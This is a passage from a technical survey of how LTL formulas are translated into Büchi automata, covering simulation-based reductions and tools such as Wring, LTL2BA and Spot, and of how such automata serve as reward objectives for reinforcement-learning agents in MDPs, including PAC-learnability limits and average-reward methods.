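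A program can compute both relations in polynomial time, but they miss some reductions. Suppose $q$ leads to one state that accepts any next letter, while $r$ leads to two states, one for letters with *goal* and one for letters without. The automaton accepts the same words from $q$ and $r$ if everything else is equal. But $r$ doesn't simulate $q$, because choosing the matching successor would require knowing the next letter in advance.

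Somenzi and Bloem found their method significantly more efficient than earlier ones on random formulas and on formulas in common use or from the literature.

In *Optimizing Buchi automata*, Etessami and Holzmann (2000) independently developed a similar combination of optimisations before, during and after the translation. Their simplification step also compares states by a strict form of simulation, and they acknowledge that looser forms could remove more.

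### Fair simulation

Fair simulation is one of these looser forms. State $r$ must still match the moves of $q$ one at a time, and its run must be accepting if the run from $q$ is, but $r$ need not be in an accepting state whenever $q$ is. More pairs of states qualify, but merging them can change what the automaton accepts.

Merging states that fairly simulate each other can change the language an automaton accepts, as a two-state automaton for G F goal shows. It enters the first state after every letter with *goal* and the second after every letter without it. Only the first is accepting. From either state, the automaton accepts exactly the words in which *goal* occurs infinitely often, and the two states fairly simulate each other. Merging them leaves one state that loops on every letter, so the automaton accepts every word if that state is accepting and no words otherwise.

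In 2001, Etessami, Wilke and Schuller proposed an intermediate relation, delayed simulation, in *Fair Simulation Relations, Parity Games, and State Space Reduction for Büchi Automata*. Whenever $q$'s run visits an accepting state, $r$'s run must visit one at the same time or later. They showed that merging states by delayed simulation preserves the accepted words and can remove substantially more states than direct simulation. Delayed simulation correctly rules out the merge in the example, since after a letter with *goal* the robot might never reach the goal again.

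Gurumurthy, Bloem and Somenzi's *Fair Simulation Minimization* (2002) uses fair simulation, a looser relation than direct simulation, to find candidate merges and arc deletions. The method tests whether each change is sound and undoes it if not, so it can safely use reductions that direct simulation misses. The successful checks together have the same complexity bound as computing fair simulation itself.

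### Later translators

Wring was slow on formulas with many fairness conditions, such as "this process runs infinitely often". In 2001, Gastin and Oddoux's *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* presented a different construction and a tool, LTL2BA. The construction starts with an *alternating* automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if every branch does. Conjunctions can run as parallel branches, so the automaton has at most one state per temporal subformula rather than one for each combination. The construction then combines these states to form a generalized Büchi automaton, which it converts into an ordinary one.

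LTL2BA removes redundant states and transitions as it creates them. Gastin and Oddoux tested it on formulas stating that a system violates "every request receives a response" even though $n$ fairness conditions hold. The generalized automaton has $2^{n+1}$ states without simplification and only 2 with it.

| Fairness conditions | Spin | Wring | LTL2BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 s | 2.6 s | 0.01 s |
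| 4 | 9,600 s | 110 s | 0.06 s |
| 6 | no result | 8,400 s | 4.0 s |
| 10 | no result | no result | 36,000 s |

Spin is a widely used model checker with its own translator. Wring's times aren't directly comparable with the others because it is written in Perl and they are written in C. Still, the choice of programming language can't explain why Wring's time rises almost eightyfold between four and six conditions. LTL2BA's time also grows exponentially, but from a much lower start.

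Spot, a software library begun in 2003, again uses the expansion rules, but stores the expansion of each formula as a BDD with separate variables for labels, X formulas and postponed obligations. Two formulas with the same BDD, such as G F p and F p ∧ G F p, have the same successors, so Spot can merge their states. Spot also includes the simulation reductions from Somenzi and Bloem's paper, adapted to automata with accepting transitions.

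Spot dropped one of Somenzi and Bloem's rewriting rules, however, which replaces F(φ ∧ G F ψ) with F φ ∧ G F ψ. Duret-Lutz explains that the first form is easier for Spot to translate because the automaton can wait in one state and guess when φ ∧ G F ψ begins to hold. With the second form, the automaton must allow at each step for φ, ψ, both or neither to begin to hold. The rule also prevented Spot from applying other useful rules.

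In Duret-Lutz's tests on 184 formulas, Wring translated 181 into automata with a total of 1,476 states, and Spot 1.0 translated all 184 with a total of 636. Converting Wring's automata to the test's format added one state to each, but without those states Wring's total would still be about twice Spot's. LBT, a 1999 tool that does almost no simplification, produced 8,415 states. Wring produced 166 nondeterministic automata, and Spot produced 50.

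By then, many researchers cared as much about reducing nondeterminism as about reducing the number of states. When a nondeterministic automaton is combined with a model, a single transition in the model can become several in the product. In *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing nondeterministic choices speeds up model checking more than reducing the number of states. Their tool, LTL3BA, modified every step of LTL2BA. On 1,000 random formulas, it produced 240 deterministic automata instead of 84 and reduced the total number of states from 24,648 to 13,244.

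Making an automaton small can conflict with making it deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton for G p₁ ∨ G p₂ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ picks at the start which label will always hold, so it needs $n + 1$ states. A deterministic one has to track which labels have held at every step so far, so it needs $2^n - 1$. With ten labels, the nondeterministic automaton has 11 states and the deterministic one has 1,023. Duret-Lutz reports that the smaller automaton works better in model checking when the program has to build the whole product, so Spot lets users choose whether to prioritize size or determinism.

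### Synthesis by solving games

Somenzi's group also used LTL for synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers. The usual method treats synthesis as a game between the controller and its environment, which the controller wins if the resulting infinite word satisfies the specification. Nondeterminism causes a more serious problem in synthesis than in model checking. The automaton for F G goal guesses when the robot has arrived for good, and a model checker can search for a correct guess afterwards, but a controller has to act before the environment makes its later moves.

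The standard remedy is a deterministic automaton with a stronger acceptance condition. The parity condition, for example, numbers each state and accepts a run if the highest number that recurs forever is even. But converting an LTL formula to such an automaton can cause doubly exponential growth. In *Safety first*, Sohail and Somenzi (2012) conclude that combining all the properties of a specification into a single game is therefore impractical, even with symbolic algorithms.

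Sohail and Somenzi's earlier conference paper gave each property its own parity condition. Sohail and Somenzi (2009) observe that most properties in typical specifications are safety properties, such as G ¬trap, or persistence properties, such as F G goal, and they used this to solve the game in two stages. Somenzi also lists a 2008 paper with Sohail and Ravi on a hybrid algorithm for LTL games, and in 2014 Sohail completed a thesis on omega-regular synthesis under Somenzi's supervision.

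The robot example shows why solving the safety part first can help, and how a game differs from an MDP. If an opponent chooses the outcome of each action, the safety requirement rules out dashing, because the opponent could send the robot into the trap, leaving only creeping to consider in the rest of the game. But the opponent can also make every attempt to creep fail, so the robot has no winning strategy. In the MDP, where chance decides the outcomes, creeping is certain to succeed in the long run.

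## From verification automata to objectives for learning agents, 2018–2026

An agent in an MDP faces chance rather than an opponent, but it must still make its automaton's choices before seeing what happens next. That rules out some very small Büchi automata. Hahn, Perez and colleagues give an example in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their automaton reads only the letters $a$ and $b$ and must guess each letter before reading it. A wrong guess ends the run. The automaton accepts every word, because for any word some run guesses every letter correctly. But if a fair coin picks the letters, an agent guesses the first $n$ correctly with probability $2^{-n}$, so its probability of producing an accepting run is 0 even though every word meets the requirement.

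### Rewards from Rabin pairs

The input determines every transition of a deterministic automaton, but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises F G goal. Deterministic Rabin automata can recognise every omega-regular objective because they have a richer acceptance condition, which consists of pairs of transition sets $(B_i, G_i)$. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often and transitions in $G_i$ infinitely often.

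In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and her co-authors turned each pair into a reward function that penalizes transitions in $B_i$ and rewards those in $G_i$. According to the 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh's group claimed that if some strategy is certain to meet the objective, at least one of these reward functions leads the agent to such a strategy, given a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

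A two-by-two grid provides a counterexample to the claim. A robot starts in one corner and can either rest or go. Going moves it to one neighbouring cell with probability $p$ and to the other with probability $1-p$. One neighbour of the start is labelled $g_0$, the other is labelled $g_1$, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot must avoid the forbidden cell and eventually stay forever at $g_0$ or forever at $g_1$. It can do this with probability 1 by going once and then resting forever.

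Each Rabin pair, however, rewards only one of the two cells. If the reward is for $g_0$ and the robot lands on $g_1$, its best option is to move on, which takes it back to the start or into the forbidden corner. At $p = 1/2$, its chance $x$ of settling at $g_0$ satisfies $x = \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12 x$, so $x = 2/3$. The other pair also gives 2/3. For general $p$, the two values are $1/(2-p)$ and $1/(1+p)$, both below 1. No choice of penalty helps, because the designer has to choose the pair beforehand, while the pair the robot should aim for depends on where it happens to land.

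### One guess and a rewarded sink

The 2018 paper instead uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and cannot be left once entered. The robot's automaton for (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) already has this form, with *waiting* as the initial part and *committed* as the final one. For other objectives, Hahn and his co-authors used a translation from a 2015 paper on probabilistic model checking. In the resulting automaton, the initial part tracks the set of all states that an ordinary Büchi automaton could be in. A single nondeterministic choice then selects some of those states, and the final part follows them deterministically.

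A single guess does little harm because the agent can postpone it. In a finite MDP, an agent that follows a positional strategy will, with probability 1, end up in a group of states that it keeps revisiting forever, and it can wait until then to guess. The learner makes this guess as part of its action, as in any product with a nondeterministic automaton.

To define the reward, the construction adds a new state, the sink, to the product. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks, and continues as before with probability $\zeta$. Only reaching the sink earns a reward, which is 1. A run that takes accepting transitions forever is certain to reach the sink eventually. This corrects the misleading comparison in section one. Without discounting, the strategy that is certain to accept every ten steps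 is worth 1, and the one that has a 0.5 chance of accepting at every step is worth 0.5.

The scheme can still overpay for failure. A run that takes $k$ accepting transitions and then none has probability $1-\zeta^k$ of having reached the sink. Raising $\zeta$ reduces the error but makes the reward rarer:

| ζ | Expected reward for ten accepting transitions before failure | Average number of accepting transitions before reaching the sink |
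|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 1,000 |

Hahn and colleagues proved that above some threshold for $\zeta$, every strategy that maximizes the chance of reaching the sink also maximizes the chance of meeting the objective. Let $f$ be the largest expected number of accepting transitions a positional strategy takes before settling into its final group of states. The chance of reaching the sink then exceeds the chance of meeting the objective by at most $(1-\zeta)f$, so it is enough for this bound to be smaller than the gap between the best strategy and the next best. With $f = 10$ and a gap of 0.05, $\zeta$ has to exceed 0.995. If some strategy is certain to meet the objective, any $\zeta$ works in theory, because only a strategy that never fails can reach the sink with probability 1.

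In practice, the choice of $\zeta$ matters, as their "deferred" test shows. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all the way along but ends in a region without any. The second has none until it reaches a region where they recur forever. The second chain succeeds with probability 1, so any $\zeta$ should work. But with low values, Q-learning gave the two chains equal values after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting mixed strategy succeeded half the time. The success rate jumped to 1 once $\zeta$ was high enough for the learner to tell the chains apart. The estimated value of the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

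That was one of 21 test models, the largest of which had 122 states. For each, a model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed the probability that the learner had found, which was 1 for all but two. These are toy problems by reinforcement learning standards, but their small size made it possible to check the results against the true optimum.

### Automata that are good for MDPs

Limit determinism is sufficient for learning, but the 2019 paper examines what is necessary. It calls an automaton *good for MDPs* if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often in the product equals the best probability of producing a word that the automaton accepts. For the next-letter automaton, these probabilities are 0 and 1, so it does not qualify. Deterministic automata always qualify, and so do the limit-deterministic automata that the usual constructions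 produce.

Simulation, the step-by-step matching that Wring used to shrink automata, preserves the property of being good for MDPs. Suppose $\mathcal{B}$ is good for MDPs, and $\mathcal{A}$ accepts the same words and simulates $\mathcal{B}$. An agent controlling $\mathcal{A}$ can run a copy of $\mathcal{B}$ alongside it, make the best choices for $\mathcal{B}$, and answer each with the matching move in $\mathcal{A}$. The match never depends on future letters, and $\mathcal{A}$'s run is accepting whenever $\mathcal{B}$'s is. Since $\mathcal{B}$ achieves the best possible probability, $\mathcal{A}$ does too, so $\mathcal{A}$ is also good for MDPs.

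Any reduction is therefore safe for learning if the smaller automaton accepts the same words and simulates the original. Hahn and colleagues cite Somenzi and Bloem's 2000 paper and the 2002 paper on fair simulation minimization for such reductions. They don't go through the individual reductions, so what follows is an inference from their argument.

Merging two states that directly simulate each other is safe because the merged automaton can copy every run of the original. Deleting an arc to $q$ is also safe if its source state has another arc to some $r$ that directly simulates $q$, since the agent can move to $r$ instead and still do everything it could have done from $q$. Deleting arcs by reverse simulation is different because it relies on the agent having been in another state earlier.

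On its own, the deletion rule can turn a usable automaton into one that forces an agent to guess the next letter, as a four-state example shows. States $q$ and $r$ allow either letter, $t$ allows only $a$, and $u$ allows only $b$. Let $q$ lead to both $t$ and $u$, let $r$ lead only to $t$, and let $t$ and $u$ each lead back to both $q$ and $r$. All four states are accepting, and a run can start in $q$ or $r$. An agent that always picks $q$ over $r$ never gets stuck. Because $q$ and $r$ have the same predecessors, each reverse-simulates the other, and both lead to $t$, so the rule permits deleting the arc from $q$ to $t$. The automaton still accepts every word, but the agent must now guess the next letter, choosing $q$ before a $b$ and $r$ before an $a$. With random letters it fails with probability 1. Merging $q$ and $r$ instead would have avoided this, so a program that applies the reductions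 in a different order might never encounter the problem.

Ordinary simulation is also stricter than necessary because it requires matching an opponent who can change course forever. Take the objective (G F a) ∨ (G F b) and an automaton that must commit to one half. An opponent could wait for the commitment and then produce only the other letter. A finite MDP under a positional strategy can't do that indefinitely. Once the run has settled, the same transitions keep recurring, and the agent can see which letter to commit to. Hahn and colleagues therefore defined a looser game in which the opponent must announce that the run has settled and name an accepting transition that will recur.

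They tried these tests on 1,000 random LTL formulas, which Spot translated into Büchi automata:

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Automaton is deterministic | 315 |
| Suitable by ordinary simulation | 103 |
| Suitable by the looser game | 12 |
| Neither test succeeded | 501 |
| No answer within 10 minutes | 69 |

The tests are incomplete, so the 501 failures don't show that those automata are unsuitable. The nondeterministic automata that passed had about 15 states on average, compared with 46 for limit-deterministic automata from Owl, another translator, for the same formulas. A few large cases account for most of that difference, and Spot's automaton was smaller for only about a quarter of the formulas.

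### When the larger automaton is easier to learn

Automaton size matters less for a model-free learner than for a model checker. A model checker can work backwards from the accepting region to find the right choices, but a learner begins by choosing at random and must find a successful run by chance. Hahn and colleagues designed *slim* automata for such learners, with at most two successors for each letter.

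In one of the paper's examples, a counter falls from 12 to 0 and stays there. The environment allows only one action, so the agent only has to learn how to control the automaton. The objective requires at least one of five conditions to hold forever from some point on: the counter is above 0, above 1, above 2, above 3, or equal to 0. (The paper's formula joins them with "and", but the first and last contradict each other, so it must mean "or".) The first four conditions are true at the start but later fail. With the same learning parameters, the agent learned the optimal strategy using a slim automaton of 275 states but not using a limit-deterministic automaton of 7 states.

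Some automata also allow the agent to recover from a wrong choice. For (F G x) ∨ (G F y), a typical limit-deterministic automaton commits to "x forever" and can't go back if y turns up later, but another automaton with equally few states can. In the 2021 *Mungojerrie* paper, Hahn and colleagues compared the two on a model with 108 decision states, in which the agent sees long, misleading stretches of one label. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning reliably found a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 when it used the automaton that allows recovery, but mostly found strategies that succeed with probability 0.5 when it used the other.

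The forgiving automaton had to be built by hand. Neither Wring nor its successors were designed to produce forgiving automata, and no paper in this series has yet described a general translator that does.

Mungojerrie exists largely to run comparisons like these. It can call Spot or Owl to translate a formula, and after learning, it computes the true probability that the learned strategy succeeds. It also includes the 2014 Rabin-based rewards for comparison, although these may give incorrect results, according to its documentation.

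One of its experiments tested a variant of the sink construction that pays 1 at every accepting transition until the run enters the sink. Two robots had to cross a slippery grid safely. Over 32,000 short training runs, Hahn and colleagues found parameter settings for which the variant consistently learned strategies that succeed with probability 1, but no such settings for the original scheme. However, the variant's estimates of success were consistently too low, even when the learned strategy was perfect. This error could be detected only with the model checker, which needs the full model.

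### What finite experience can guarantee

The threshold for $\zeta$ depends on the unknown environment, and no result so far bounds how long learning takes. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no such bound is possible for most objectives. They used the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) standard, under which the learner must, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, return a strategy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. An LTL objective is PAC-learnable exactly when the first $k$ steps of a run, for some fixed $k$, always determine whether the run satisfies it. "The label holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but F goal, G ¬trap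 and F G goal do not.

An example with two actions shows why. One leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a permanent trap with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent must eventually reach the goal but doesn't know which action is which. Until one of these events occurs, it can only guess. After $N$ steps, the chance that one has occurred is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion, that chance is about one in a thousand after a million steps. For any $N$ the designer allows, there is an environment with $p$ so small that the agent will probably still be guessing after $N$ steps.

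This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, which establishes that a good enough $\zeta$ exists but not that the learner can know when it has one. Yang and colleagues classify the sink construction as a method that changes the problem, because its objective matches the LTL formula only in the limit. They also list another option, assuming more about the environment.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) did this in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* by adding a parameter called the *ε-recurrence time* $T$. This is the number of steps within which, under every positional strategy, a run visits each state of its final group twice with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the example with two actions, $T$ grows as $p$ shrinks, so knowing $T$ rules out exactly the environments that defeat the learner.

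Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, so it is model-based. It treats any state-action pair it has tried fewer than $k$ times as if it led straight to success, computes the best strategy for this optimistic model, and follows it for $T$ steps. The optimism draws the agent towards what it has not yet explored. The algorithm stops when the strategy can no longer reach any unfamiliar pair within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting strategy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best, and the number of steps spent on substantially worse strategies grows at most polynomially, roughly as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

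A polynomial bound can still require a very large number of samples. The researchers tested a small grid in which an agent has to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, $T$ was 19, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.05. With these values, their formula sets $k$ at about 71 million samples for each state and action. The program took about 40 minutes to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a strategy within 0.3 of the best. Every strategy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that $k$ may be much larger than necessary.

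Someone also has to supply $T$. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound from the smallest transition probability, but for this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is roughly 20 billion steps instead of 19. So the reply to the impossibility result is sound, but it is of little help to a designer who doesn't know much about the environment.

### Learning in a single lifetime

All of these experiments let the agent restart from the initial state as many times as it needs, but a robot that learns on the job may not be able to. If it commits too early and then leaves the goal, its automaton stays in *dead*, and it can earn no more reward however well it behaves.

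The average-reward method of Kazemi and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026, resets the automaton instead of the environment. The agent may return the automaton to its initial state at any time, for a penalty $c$. Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, and the agent maximizes its undiscounted average reward per step. Adding the resets as rejecting transitions gives an automaton that simulates the original, so Kazemi and colleagues could use the 2019 result on simulation to show that the new automaton is still good for MDPs.

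The method assumes that every state of the world can be reached from every other and that the objective is an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the front. F G goal is such a property. The robot's full requirement is not, because it includes G ¬trap, which a single visit to the trap permanently violates, so an agent that can't start again can't recover from an early mistake.

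Under these assumptions the best probability of success is always 0 or 1, so the agent never has to trade a higher chance of success against more frequent reward. It might still get more reward by breaking the requirement and resetting. Suppose one strategy meets the requirement and takes one accepting transition every ten steps, for an average reward of 0.1. Another commits, takes eight accepting transitions, breaks the requirement and resets, all within ten steps, for an average of $(8+c)/10$. The second strategy has the higher average whenever $c$ is above −7. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always prevents this, but how large depends on the environment, as it did with $\zeta$.

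They compared their method with the sink construction and a related 2020 scheme with two discount factors. In tests without restarts, they gave each method 200 random parameter settings per problem and 10 million steps per setting. The older methods never found a successful strategy on many problems, while the new one succeeded with some settings on every problem. When the older methods could restart, the advantage mostly disappeared. With parameters tuned by hand, the new method was outright fastest on three of ten problems. It took 1 second on the smaller frozen-lake grid, compared with 20 for the sink construction, but 16 seconds on a grid problem with 1,296 states, compared with 3.

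The journal version also lets the designer add an ordinary reward, which the agent maximizes among the strategies that meet the objective. Sometimes no finite-memory strategy can reach the maximum. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying in one cell but must visit another infinitely often. If it stays for $k$ steps between visits, it earns $k/(k+2)$ on average, so it can always do better by staying longer, and it averages 1 only if the stays grow without limit. The method instead produces a finite-memory strategy as close to the optimum as the designer likes. On seven test problems with up to 896 product states, the learned strategies met the objective with probability 1 and came within about 0.1 of the best average reward.
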